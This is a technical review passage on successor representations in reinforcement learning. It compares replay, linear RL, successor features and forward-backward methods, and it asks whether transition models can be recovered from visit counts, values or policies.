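In the third version that Russek and colleagues studied, the agent stores its past transitions and replays them between decisions. Its visit counts are for pairs of states and actions. For each stored step from s to s′ after action a, it applies this update:

M(sa,·) ← M(sa,·) + α [ e_sa + γM(s′a*,·) − M(sa,·) ]

The action a* is the best action in s′ according to the current counts and rewards, even if the agent took a different action there at the time, so replay can change the policy as well as the counts. In the islands example, suppose the agent replays an old trip to B after learning the new chances of 0.85 for B1 and 0.15 for B2. It took B2 on that trip, but the best action on B is now B1, so the row for sailing to B shifts to B1. With α = 1, one replayed trip to each island is enough for the agent to choose B.

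It also deals with the crossed paths, because the agent replays its old step from 1 to 3 and copies the corrected counts for state 3 into the row for state 1. Its memory still contains old steps from 3 to 5, which could undo the correction, so the agent replays recent transitions more often than old ones.

Large mazes require much more replay, because information moves back only one step at a time and the agent draws memories at random. In the policy revaluation test, Russek and colleagues gave the agent 10,000 samples after introducing the larger reward, and it then took the best route. They compared this agent with Sutton's Dyna agent, which replays experience to update stored values rather than visit counts. The table shows which agents chose correctly on the first trial after each change.

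| Agent | New reward, old route choices still useful | Blocked path | New reward that requires a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | No | No | No |
| M learned from direct experience | Yes | No | No |
| M recomputed from a one-step model | Yes | Yes | No |
| M with enough replay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| M with too little replay | Yes | No | No |
| Dyna with enough replay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
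| Dyna with too little replay | No | No | No |
| Full model-based planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two replay agents differ when they have little time to rest. Without enough replay, the Dyna agent is no better than a model-free one, while the agent with M can still use new rewards.

Whether replay counts as learning a model depends partly on the definition of "model". The agent never calculates a transition probability, but one could estimate P by counting its stored transitions, and the agent chains those transitions together much as a planner chains the steps of a model. The agent therefore has one-step knowledge of the environment, even though it does no planning when it chooses.

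### Linear reinforcement learning

Planning takes a lot of computation because the best action now depends on the best action at the next step, and so on to the end. Piray and Daw avoid most of this work by changing the problem slightly. Their agent has a default policy and receives a penalty for departing from it. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's policy is from the default. With this penalty, the agent can find the optimal values by solving a set of linear equations, hence the name linear reinforcement learning. The approach builds on Emanuel Todorov's work in control engineering.

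In a task that ends in one of several terminal states, such as the four boats, the equation is

exp(V/λ) = D T exp(R/λ)

V lists the values of the non-terminal states, and R lists the rewards in the terminal states. T contains the probabilities of moving directly from each non-terminal state to each terminal state under the default policy. D, which Piray and Daw call the default representation, describes how the agent moves among the non-terminal states before it reaches a terminal one. If the non-terminal states have no rewards or costs, D equals M for the default policy with γ = 1.

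For an island, the equation reduces to one line. If the default policy takes boat b with probability d(b), then

V = λ log Σ_b d(b) exp(R(b)/λ)

This is a soft version of taking the maximum. Suppose that from long habit the agent's default is to take A2 and B2 with probability 0.9 and the other boats with probability 0.1, and that the boats now pay 0.675, 0.325, 0.85 and 0.15. The island values depend on λ:

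| λ | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.36 | 0.22 | A |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.62 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.83 | B |

When λ is large, departing from habit is penalized so heavily that the values are averages over the old choices, as they would be for a successor agent. As λ shrinks, the values approach those of the best boats and the agent chooses more like a model-based one. The value of λ also affects what the agent does on arrival. On island B, it would take B1 with a probability of about 18% at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 0.1.

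Kahn and Daw note that the precision required rises steeply as λ approaches zero, and they suggest this as a reason why a brain might use an intermediate λ. At λ = 0.01, for example, the equation includes exp(85), or about 8 × 10³⁶. The agent's values also depend on the default policy. If it gave B1 a probability of exactly zero, the agent would value island B at 0.15 however small λ was. Piray and Daw mostly used a default that makes all available moves equally likely, which avoids this problem.

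In 100 simulations on random decision trees with seven levels, where the agent had to find the lowest-cost path to the bottom, the method's average cost was close to optimal. In a 10 by 10 maze, it found the shortest path between every pair of squares using a D computed only once. It also passed the policy revaluation test without any change to D. After a barrier appeared, D had to change, but the matrix identity described earlier meant that updating it took little computation.

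The method has trouble when transitions are random. Piray and Daw give an example in which one option leads to a state where either action yields +10 or −10 with equal probability. The other option is worth more on average, but the agent picks the first. It calculates values as if it could steer towards the +10, because the equation treats every possible transition as a choice.

The equation for linear reinforcement learning includes the one-step probabilities in T, so the agent needs at least part of a transition model, even though the method looks like a successor representation with a better way of reading off values. The agent does avoid repeatedly searching for the best action at every step.

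### Choosing among several stored policies

*SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) learns features of future visits under one fixed policy and uses them to score each action for a new reward. If the features are exact, taking the best-scoring action in every state is one round of policy improvement, and further rounds would need new features. The successor agent on the islands made one such round of improvement. After the second change, its old policy would have earned 0.325 on island A, and the agent earned 0.675 by taking A1, but it didn't discover that B was better. Artificial agents can reduce their dependence on one policy by storing several.

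Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extend this step to a library of policies. The agent stores successor features ψᵢ(s,a) for each policy i. When the reward weights w change, it values every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value overall:

a = argmax_a maxᵢ ψᵢ(s,a)·w

This is generalised policy improvement. Suppose the islands agent has stored two policies, one that takes A2 and B2 and another that takes A1 and B1. After the second change, sailing to A is worth 0.325 under the first policy and 0.675 under the second, and sailing to B is worth 0.15 under the first and 0.85 under the second. The highest of these values is 0.85, so the agent sails to B. If neither stored policy had taken B1, the agent would have sailed to A.

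Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is never worse than any policy in the library, apart from a loss due to errors in the estimates. It can be better than all of them, because the agent may follow different stored policies in different states. If each stored policy was optimal for some earlier reward, the loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε )

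The term ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance between the new reward weights and those of an earlier task j, φ_max is the largest size of a feature vector, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. The formula supports the intuition that an agent does well if it has solved a similar task before, but the guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.9, features of size 1 and no estimation errors, a distance of 0.1 from the nearest earlier task allows a loss of 2, which is more than the agent can ever get in the islands game.

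The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In a simulated space with four rooms, an agent had to pick up good objects, avoid bad ones and reach a goal. The rewards for the three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. The agent with successor features earned on average more than twice as much reward as one that reused old policies by another method, which earned about twice as much as standard Q-learning. A second experiment used a simulated robot arm with 12 target positions. As the agent trained on only four of them, it also got better at reaching the other eight.

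In both experiments, only the rewards changed. The theorems assume that every task has the same transitions. If the transitions along the policies' paths changed, the features stored for every policy would be outdated, and the agent would be choosing among wrong predictions. Generalised policy improvement doesn't require the agent to learn a one-step model, but it doesn't let the agent replan after a transition changes.

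### Forward-backward representations

A library can store only so many policies. Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, replace it with a continuous family. Each policy π_z has a code z, which is a short list of numbers, and two neural networks together approximate the successor measure of every policy in the family:

M_z(s,a,s′,a′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′)

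The forward network F depends on the starting state and action and on the policy the agent follows. The backward network B depends only on the future state and action, and ρ is how common that pair is in the recorded data. During training, the agent samples many codes z and trains both networks by temporal-difference learning. For each code, the policy π_z takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z.

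When someone specifies a new reward r, the agent calculates

z = E[ B(s,a) r(s,a) ]

as an average over the recorded data. This code stands for both the reward and a policy suited to it, so the agent can act immediately. On the islands, B could simply have one feature for each boat, and with suitable scaling z would be the list of the four rewards. An agent that had trained on many such lists would already have learned that 0.675, 0.325, 0.85 and 0.15 call for sailing to B and taking B1. The planning is still there, but the agent did it during training.

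The policy it retrieves isn't always good, because the features in B may be unable to represent the new reward and the networks have errors. The policy may also lead to states that are rare in the recorded data, where the value estimates are unreliable. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, try to correct this without retraining the networks. Their method starts from the usual code and adjusts it by gradient ascent to increase the estimated reward. For each candidate code, the networks estimate the ratio of how often its policy would visit each recorded state and action to how often that pair appears in the data. The agent reweights the recorded rewards by these ratios. Penalties keep the ratios from becoming extreme and the code from moving too far. The paper reports better performance than existing methods in simulated humanoid movement, continuous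 control and long navigation tasks.

Distance causes a separate difficulty, because F and B have to describe short and long journeys with the same few features. Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such representations may be more reliable over short distances, and therefore break long journeys into parts. They proved that an agent can calculate the visit counts for following one policy to a subgoal g and then switching to another, from the counts of the two policies alone:

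M_switch(s,·) = M₁(s,·) + [ M₁(s,g) / M₁(g,g) ] × [ M₂(g,·) − M₁(g,·) ]

The fraction is the average discount by the time the agent reaches g. For example, suppose that under policy 1 the agent sails to island B and takes B2, and under policy 2 it takes B1 once it is on the island. With γ = 0.9, the fraction for reaching B from home is 0.9. Policy 1 has a count of 0.81 for B2, and switching to policy 2 on the island moves 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from B2 to B1. In the paper's experiments, an agent that selected subgoals this way did better than versions without subgoals, and matched the best hierarchical methods on goal-reaching tasks.

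The basic method and these improvements can all choose an action without an explicit one-step model. But they all rely on predictions learned in one environment, and a new wall would make those predictions wrong for many policies.

### Planning over sequences of policies

An agent might also plan several switches between policies. In their 2026 work on jumpy world models, Farebrother and colleagues do this with the geometric horizon models described earlier. Each policy is meant to reach a particular subgoal, and at every step the agent has a fixed probability of moving on to the next policy in the sequence. To evaluate a sequence, the planner generates a state that the first policy might reach, then a state that the second might reach from there, and so on. It adds up the rewards in these states, weighting each by how much of the discounted future the agent would spend under the corresponding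 policy.

The planner generated 256 candidate sequences in the maze tasks and 1,024 in the tasks with a robot arm and cubes. It took the first action of the best sequence and planned again as needed. If the agent switches policies after every step, the method reduces to planning single actions with a one-step model. If the agent takes one action and then follows the same policy forever, the method reduces to generalised policy improvement, the restricted planner in the comparison reported earlier.

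The researchers trained five types of policy and measured how often each succeeded alone and with planning. The table gives success rates for two of them, averaged over three training runs. One imitates recorded behaviour directly, and the other is a hierarchical version of the first.

| Task | Imitation alone | With planning | Hierarchical imitation alone | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 49% | 85% | 94% | 94% |
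| Large maze | 18% | 73% | 78% | 92% |
| Giant maze | 0% | 3% | 42% | 79% |
| One cube | 90% | 99% | 80% | 97% |
| Two cubes | 15% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Three cubes | 9% | 92% | 64% | 83% |
| Four cubes | 0% | 76% | 24% | 67% |

Planning made up for almost all of the simple policy's weakness in the cube tasks, which consist of short movements that the policy could already make. It helped little in the giant maze, where the simple policy probably couldn't complete even the separate stretches reliably. The researchers also compared their planner with HIQL and SHARSA, two methods that learn to choose subgoals or skills during training. With four cubes, HIQL succeeded 0% of the time and SHARSA 9%, against 67% for the planner with hierarchical policies. In the giant maze, HIQL reached 65% and SHARSA 56%, against 79% for the planner. HIQL was slightly ahead in the medium maze, at 96% against 94%.

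This method amounts to learning a different kind of model. The agent chains predicted future states together, as a model-based planner does, but each prediction can span many steps of following a policy. If the discount factor is zero, each prediction covers a single step and the network is an ordinary transition model. The successor representation's dependence on a policy becomes less of a problem, because the planner can choose the policy for each prediction. The networks still learn from recordings of a fixed environment, and the tests changed only the goals.

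### Successor features for changed transitions

Few methods based on successor features even attempt to deal with new transitions. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, do attempt it, on the assumption that the transition probabilities in every environment are weighted sums of the same known features. A list of weights p describes the environment in the way that w describes the rewards. The agent learns a table τ for each state and action, and estimates values as

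Q(s,a) = p·τ(s,a)·w

When the environment changes, someone supplies a new p and the agent recalculates its values without further training.

The calculation is exact only for the first step after the change. Beyond that step, τ still reflects the environment in which the agent learned it. In the crossed-paths example, an agent that had learned only the original paths would value state 3 correctly once given the new weights, because the change affects the very next step. From state 1, however, the next step still leads to 3, and the agent would then predict the old continuation to 5. It would therefore value state 1 at 8.1, making the same mistake as before.

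To do better, the agent needs experience of several environments, including some that resemble the new one. Nikulski and colleagues trained theirs in four versions of a three-by-four grid with a good exit and a bad one. The agent moved in the intended direction with probability 0.65 or 0.95 and otherwise slipped sideways, and each step carried a small or a larger penalty. They then tested it on 620 combinations of slipperiness and penalty within those ranges, giving it the true weights each time. It chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for an agent with ordinary successor features trained in the same four environments. The second agent could not represent how slippery the floor was, and it was most accurate near the middle of the range.

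The result shows that successor features can adapt to some new transitions, but the test was easy. The grid was tiny, and slipperiness changes in the same way everywhere, unlike a barrier or a crossed path. The researchers' theoretical guarantee also weakens quickly as environments diverge, because one of its terms multiplies the largest difference between the new transitions and those in the agent's library by 2γ/(1 − γ)³, which is 1,800 at γ = 0.9.

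The method also depends on a model, since the features and the weights p together specify every transition probability. In a small environment, the features could have one entry for every possible transition, and p would then contain the transition model, up to a scaling factor.

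## Recovering one from the other

To cope with new transitions, Nikulski and colleagues' agent needed a list of weights that can amount to a full transition model. Whether an ordinary successor representation also contains a transition model depends on what we mean by "contains". We might mean that someone with enough computing time could work out P from M, that an agent with M can do the same calculations as an agent with P when choosing an action, or that an agent learns both by the same rule. The answers can differ, because an agent may have all the information for a calculation and never do it.

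### From transitions to visit counts

In terms of information, P contains M for every policy. To get M for a policy π, we average the transition probabilities over the policy's actions and then use the formula from earlier:

P_π(s,s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a), and then M = (I − γP_π)⁻¹

The inverse always exists when γ is below 1. Take a world with two states, in which the agent can "stay" or "switch" and both actions always work. At γ = 0.5, the same transition model gives a different M for each policy:

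| Policy | Row of M for state 1 | Row of M for state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always switch | [1.333, 0.667] | [0.667, 1.333] |
| Always stay | [2, 0] | [0, 2] |
| Toss a coin | [1.5, 0.5] | [0.5, 1.5] |

An agent that has learned M has only the table for its own policy. An agent with P can compute the table for any policy by inverting a matrix. With 1,000 states, the inversion takes around a billion multiplications by standard methods, while calculating one state's value from a stored M takes 1,000.

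### From visit counts back to transitions

We can also run the formula backwards. If M is the inverse of I − γP_π, then

P_π = (I − M⁻¹)/γ

For the policy that always switches, M⁻¹ is [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]], and the formula correctly gives [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. An exact M therefore determines every transition probability under the agent's own policy. A single entry can be ambiguous about when the agent arrives, but the other entries resolve the ambiguity. In the corridor, for example, the count of 0.9 for s2 shows that the agent passes through s2 on its way to s3.

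Carvalho and colleagues call M a compilation of the transition matrix and write that it discards information about individual transitions. Their M starts counting at the next state, but the same reasoning applies, because P_π = M(I + γM)⁻¹ under their definition. Their description is right about what an agent can look up quickly but wrong about what someone could calculate from the whole table, at least for transitions averaged over the policy's actions.

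To recover the transitions for each action separately, we need the action-conditional successor representation. Let M_a be the table whose row for each state holds the visit counts for taking action a there and following π afterwards. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the relation between M_a and P_a, the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, in both directions:

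M_a = I + γP_aM, and therefore P_a = (M_a − I)M⁻¹/γ

Subtracting I removes the visit to the current state. Multiplying by M⁻¹ removes everything after the first step, and dividing by γ undoes the discount on that step.

In the two-state world, the policy always switches, but the agent may still know what would follow if it stayed once, which is M_stay = [[1.667, 0.333], [0.333, 1.667]]. Subtracting I leaves [[0.667, 0.333], [0.333, 0.667]]. Multiplying by M⁻¹ gives [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]], and dividing by 0.5 gives the identity matrix, which is correct because staying leads each state to itself.

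An agent that knows its policy and has the counts for every action doesn't need to store M separately, because each row of M is the policy-weighted average of the action-conditional rows. In a task that never ends, we can also calculate γ, because each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ). An exact action-conditional successor representation for one policy therefore contains the same information as a transition model. It also determines M for every other policy, because we can recover P and compute M from it.

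The computations still differ. Suppose state 1 gives a reward of 1 and state 2 gives nothing. The agent multiplies its counts by these rewards and values staying in state 1 at 1.667 and switching at 1.333. It correctly stays, but staying for good is worth 2. To get that number, the agent would have to either recover P and plan, or change its policy and learn new counts.

For the same reason, the successor agent wrongly chose island A after the second change in rewards. Counts for every action would have contained enough information to find boat B1, but the agent only multiplied its old counts by the new rewards.

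### Missing actions, outdated rows and small errors

Without action-conditional rows, M contains no information about actions the policy never takes. If "stay" were broken and moved the agent to the other state, M for the always-switch policy would be the same. A policy that tries both actions doesn't solve the problem, because M then describes their average. The coin-tossing agent's table, with rows [1.5, 0.5] and [0.5, 1.5], would also be correct in a world where both actions led to a random state. Having tables for several known policies helps, since each gives a different average. With one table for always staying and another for always switching, an agent could recover the effects of both actions.

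The formulas also require all the rows to describe the same world. In the crossed-paths example, the agent learned that state 3 now leads to 6, but its row for state 1 still had 0.81 for state 5. For the step from state 1, the inverse formula applied to that table gives "probabilities" of 1 for state 3, 0.9 for state 5 and −0.9 for state 6. They add up to 1, but a probability can't be negative. An engineer who found a negative value would know that the table contained errors or was partly out of date, but could not tell from that number alone which row to correct.

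Small errors matter more when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, each row in the two-state world adds up to 100. For state 1, the row for switching is [50.25, 49.75] and the row for staying is [50.75, 49.25]. If an agent's first count for staying is about 1% too low and its second about 1% too high, its row for staying matches the row for switching, and the formula wrongly gives a probability of 1 for moving to state 2. At γ = 0.5, the first count would have to be 20% too low and the second twice its true size to produce the same mistake.

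The counts grow as γ rises, but in this example the difference made by the first step stays at about half a visit. An agent's M could be accurate enough for choosing between distant rewards but not for recovering P. This matters particularly for large tasks, where agents learn M with neural networks and often use a γ of 0.99.

### Features that predict their own future

When there are too many states for a table, what can we recover from successor features? Lehnert and Littman answered this for agents whose features satisfy an extra condition. They defined a one-step linear model, written here as L_a, which predicts the expected features after action a:

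φ(s)L_a = E[φ(s′)], given s and a

An agent can chain these matrices together to predict the expected features, and from them the expected reward, after any sequence of actions. Lehnert and Littman compared this with a long-run linear model, G_a, which predicts the successor features from the current features:

φ(s)G_a = ψ(s,a)

If Ḡ is the average of G_a over the actions, which corresponds to a policy of acting at random, the two models can satisfy G_a = I + γL_aḠ. This equation has the same form as the relation between M_a and P_a.

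Lehnert and Littman proved an exact result for features that sort states into groups, with one feature per group. In a three-by-three grid where the agent earns a reward for entering the right-hand column, for example, the agent needs to know its column but not its row, so three groups are enough. Suppose an agent can predict the immediate rewards and the successor features exactly from the group alone, for every state and action. Then any two states in a group have the same expected rewards, and the same chance of moving to each group, for every action. Computer scientists call such states bisimilar. The agent needs to be able to predict the successor features this way for only one policy. The group is then enough to predict them for every policy that depends only on the group.

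The theorem requires enough groups for such a sorting to exist. It also covers only successor features that the agent can calculate linearly from the features. Barreto and colleagues' method doesn't require this linearity, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to it.

For features that can take any values, Lehnert and Littman proved approximate versions. If the agent predicts successor features for random behaviour with little error, and the relation between G_a and L_a nearly holds, then a one-step linear model exists that also has little error. If ε_r is the largest error in predicting immediate rewards and ε_p the largest in predicting the next features, the error in the value of any policy based on the features is at most

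(ε_r + γ ε_p ‖v‖)/(1 − γ)

Here v is the list of weights used to compute the policy's value from the features. The errors reach zero together, but at γ = 0.99 the bound allows a value error 100 times as large as the error in one reward.

Even when all these errors are zero, the one-step model predicts average features, which may not determine P. In one of Lehnert and Littman's examples, state A always leads to C, which gives a reward of 0.5 at every step from then on. State B leads with equal probability to D or E, one of which gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other 0. A and B have the same features, and C, D and E have features [0, 0.5, 0.5], [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1]. The expected features after A and after B are therefore both [0, 0.5, 0.5]. An agent with these features predicts the expected rewards correctly but cannot distinguish A's certain outcome from B's random one.

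Their experiments support the equivalence between the two linear models. In a grid of 100 squares with a puddle to avoid, they compressed the squares into 80 numbers and trained both kinds of model. The long-run model was slightly better at predicting rewards and the one-step model at predicting values, but the researchers considered the differences insignificant.

In another test, they learned features in one grid and reused them in a second grid with different barriers and rewards. An agent using these features found a good policy from less data than one that learned a full transition table from scratch. An agent using features learned by predicting the first grid's optimal values almost always failed. The first agent still had to learn from data in the second grid, but it could reuse the grouping of squares to treat alike because both grids had much the same layout.

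### Recovering transitions from values

Some agents store only values, without visit counts. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows that an observer can often still recover the transitions if the agent has learned values for enough different goals.

Each goal g has its own reward function r_g, which in their version pays on arrival in the next state. The agent has values Q_g(s,a) and V_g(s) for each goal, and the Bellman equation is

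Q_g(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) H_g(s′), where H_g(s′) = r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)

In ordinary value learning, the environment is fixed and the agent adjusts Q until the equation holds. P-learning, a method from Letcher and colleagues, does the reverse. It holds Q fixed, starts with a guess for P and calculates the values this guess implies for every goal. It then adjusts P to bring these values closer to the agent's, and repeats. This requires the agent's values and policies, the rewards and γ, but no further steps in the environment.

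For each state and action, there is one equation per goal and one unknown probability per possible next state. The numbers H_g(s′) form a table with a row for each goal and a column for each state. The equations have a unique solution if the columns are linearly independent, which Letcher and colleagues call the full-rank condition. This requires at least as many goals as states. If the condition fails, several transition models may fit the values equally well, and which one P-learning finds depends on the initial guess.

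Successor representations are a special case of this. Suppose that there is one goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for arriving there, and that the agent follows the same policy whatever the goal. Then Q_g(s,a) is the expected discounted number of visits to g from the next step onwards. The Q-values for action a form the matrix (M_a − I)/γ, and the numbers H form M itself. (If the reward were for the current state, the Q-values would simply be M_a.) The Bellman equation becomes

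(M_a − I)/γ = P_aM

Solving this for P_a gives Lehnert and Littman's formula.

Letcher and colleagues proved that the full-rank condition always holds in this special case. They also proved that if the absolute errors in the Q-values for a state and action add up to no more than ε, the errors in the recovered probabilities add up to at most 4ε/(1 − 2ε). For ε = 0.01 the bound is about 0.04, and it doesn't grow as γ approaches 1. The two-state example is consistent with this, because the counts themselves grew there. At γ = 0.99, the Q-values for a state and action add up to 100, so a total error of 0.01 is one part in 10,000.

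If the agent follows a different policy for each goal, the condition can fail, but rarely does. Letcher and colleagues give a three-state example in which it fails only when γ is exactly 1/√2 (about 0.71).

### How many goals are enough

When nothing in the environment is random, the values for a single goal may be enough to identify which state comes next. In the corridor, the values of the three states were 8.1, 9 and 10. The agent gets no reward in s1, so the next state must be worth 8.1/0.9 = 9, and only s2 has that value. This matching works whenever every state has a different value, but it fails in a maze with two squares at the same distance from the goal, because they have equal values.

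If transitions may be random, the values in the corridor no longer determine them. A step from s1 that leads to s3 with a probability of about 0.47 and otherwise stays in s1 also gives an average next value of 9. Storing values for more policies or discount factors doesn't always help. Suppose one state leads to three others, where the agent remains forever and collects a reward of 0, 1 or 2 at each step, depending on the state. Probabilities of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 give the same average value as 1/2, 0 and 1/2 under every policy and discount factor, but values for a second reward function could distinguish them.

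Letcher and colleagues tested the method in FourRooms, a grid of 68 squares divided into four rooms. They trained agents on some goals, recovered a transition model from the values and used it to plan for two new goals.

| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Reward on new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Every move works | 1 | Optimal |
| Wind turns half of the moves by 90 degrees | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
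| Four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The researchers made the first two problems easier. In the version without randomness, they added random noise to the rewards so that different squares would have different values. In the windy version, they built into the method the fact that a move could end only on the current square or one of its four neighbours. This leaves five unknown probabilities that add up to 1, so four goals are just enough in theory. The third result is more surprising, because the general guarantee requires 68 goals.

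They also trained agents to move the fingertip of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to four target positions. The recovered model was accurate enough for near-optimal planning on three new tasks, including one that required the joints to reach a certain speed, which no training goal had rewarded. Across 42 network sizes, agents that earned more reward had more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

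In Reacher, the agent's Q-values were far less accurate than the model recovered from them, with a normalised squared error of 0.57 compared with 0.00012 for the model. Part of the model's accuracy may come from the network used for recovery, which predicts the next state as the current one plus a correction that starts near zero. Its initial prediction is therefore close to the current state, which is already a good guess if the arm moves only a little at each step. But this could not explain the successful planning, which depends on what each action does.

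Letcher and colleagues describe the recovered model as implicit in the agent. It is the model that best fits the agent's values, but the method doesn't show that the agent predicts states when it acts. In these experiments, the agent chose actions by looking up Q-values, and the planning for new goals happened outside the agent.

### Recovering transitions from behaviour

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an observer can recover from the policy alone. Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence, such as reaching one state and then another, and can offer alternatives. Its depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

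The proof uses goals that force a choice between two alternatives. Suppose, for example, that a robot must bet on whether a move will succeed more than k times in 50 attempts, and that its first action reveals its bet. If it bets on "more" at k = 29 but against it at k = 31, the move probably succeeds about 60% of the time. Repeating this for other moves gives a full transition model. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in each probability P is at most

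√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error bound is 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 would require goals with a depth of 5,001. At depth 51, a failure rate of 0.5 raises the bound only to 0.14, so an agent that often fails can still reveal a lot. Rare events are harder to recover because the error can be large relative to their true probability. For P = 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, so the estimate could be three times the true probability, or zero.

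The theorem requires a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, with fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violated the competence assumption, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents did as badly as possible on some goals but performed well on average. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

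The result is different for myopic agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from the policy of an optimal myopic agent. Such an agent might still have a model, because the theorem limits only what an observer can infer from the policy. At γ = 0, the successor measure for each action is the distribution of the next state, so an agent could store all of P and still act myopically.

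Letcher and colleagues, who include Richens, criticise how much competence the theorem assumes. By their count, the number of goals the agent must be competent at is the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or 100,000 goals for 20 states, five actions and a depth of 50. They also note that the theorem doesn't cover continuous states or the more realistic case of agents trained on single-step goals.

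Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is right if it means that an agent with such broad abilities must have information about the transitions. It doesn't follow that the agent must learn by predicting the next state, or that it must plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not what the agent uses it for. Model-free training could therefore still produce such an agent if it led the agent to learn about the transitions.

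The theorem also has little bearing on a typical successor agent. An agent that relies on counts from a single old policy will fail at many goals, as it did on the islands, so it doesn't meet the theorem's assumption of competence. Its action-conditional counts may still contain all of P.

### Models that predict only value

Even a model-based agent may lack a full transition model, because some learn only what they need to predict value. Christopher Grimm and colleagues named this idea the value equivalence principle. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same results in the Bellman equation for every pairing of them. An agent can then use whichever model is easier to learn.

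In the islands example, the coin-tossing agent valued both islands at 0.45. A model that wrongly has the agent arrive at B when it sails for A would therefore still predict the correct value from home under that policy and those rewards. If the agent began to pick the better boats, the islands would have different values, and the model would predict the wrong value for sailing to A.

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, is the best-known example of this approach. It represents its situation in a form that lets it predict rewards for a number of steps, then adds an estimate of the value after that. Letcher and colleagues list it among methods that learn value-equivalent models without checking whether those models match the true transitions. Such an agent plans by chaining steps, but it may hold less information about P than a successor agent with exact counts for every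 action.

Lehnert and Littman warn that learning to predict value can also make an agent treat different states alike. In one example, two states have the same values under random behaviour but different best actions. An agent that merges them cannot follow the optimal policy, because it has to act the same way in both. The two states have different successor features, so an agent that learned features from those would keep them apart.

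Adding more value functions and policies narrows the set of equivalent models. Letcher and colleagues cite a result by Grimm and colleagues that only the true model remains if the value functions are varied enough to represent any list of values and there are as many sufficiently different policies as actions. P-learning uses a similar principle, since each new goal rules out models that fit the earlier goals.

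### Is a successor representation a model?

Researchers disagree about whether to call the successor representation model-free, a model, or something in between. Separating information, computation and learning resolves much of this disagreement.

| What the agent has | Information about P | How it evaluates actions | How it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model | All of it | Chains steps together | Counts transitions |
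| M for one policy | The average over the policy's actions | Multiplies counts by rewards | Temporal-difference learning |
| Action-conditional M | All of it, if exact | Multiplies counts by rewards | Temporal-difference learning |
| Successor features | Depends on the features | Multiplies feature totals by weights | Temporal-difference learning |
| Value-equivalent model | What the chosen values depend on | Chains steps together | Fits rewards and values |
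| Values for many goals | All of it, if the goals are varied enough | Looks up values | Temporal-difference learning |

The case for calling successor methods "model-free" rests on their learning rule. Lehnert and Littman group earlier successor-feature methods with model-free learning, and they proved a close equivalence between the two. When rewards are a weighted sum of features, a model-free agent and a successor agent have the same values after every update if they have the same experience, learning rate and initial value estimates, and both use linear functions of the same features. In the corridor, for example, the successor agent valued s1 at 0, 0 and 8.1 after its first three walks, and a model-free agent updating V directly would have had the same values.

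This equivalence holds only until the reward weights change. The successor agent can then adjust its values immediately, while the model-free agent cannot. "Model-free" therefore accurately describes how the successor agent learns M, but it leaves out the information about states that lets the agent make this adjustment.

Janner takes the opposite view and calls the successor representation "a long-horizon, policy-dependent dynamics model". For Janner, whether a method predicts states or rewards matters less than whether it handles the distant future during training or when the agent acts. The inverse formulas support calling M a model in terms of the information it contains, particularly when it has rows for every action. In terms of computation, however, Janner's own distinction groups M with value functions, because both handle the distant future during training. Even if we call M a model,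 an agent that only multiplies it by rewards will make the mistakes described earlier when its policy needs to change.

Carvalho and colleagues treat the successor representation as a third kind of method, alongside model-based and model-free ones. Their distinction between running a model forward and looking up stored answers fits the way a successor agent normally chooses actions. Russek and colleagues also place it between the two, because an agent can learn M with a model-free mechanism and then adjust to some changes as a model-based agent would. Lehnert and Littman place successor features in general between the two as well, but they call their own linear version strictly model-based because an agent can use it to predict the expected rewards of any sequence of actions.

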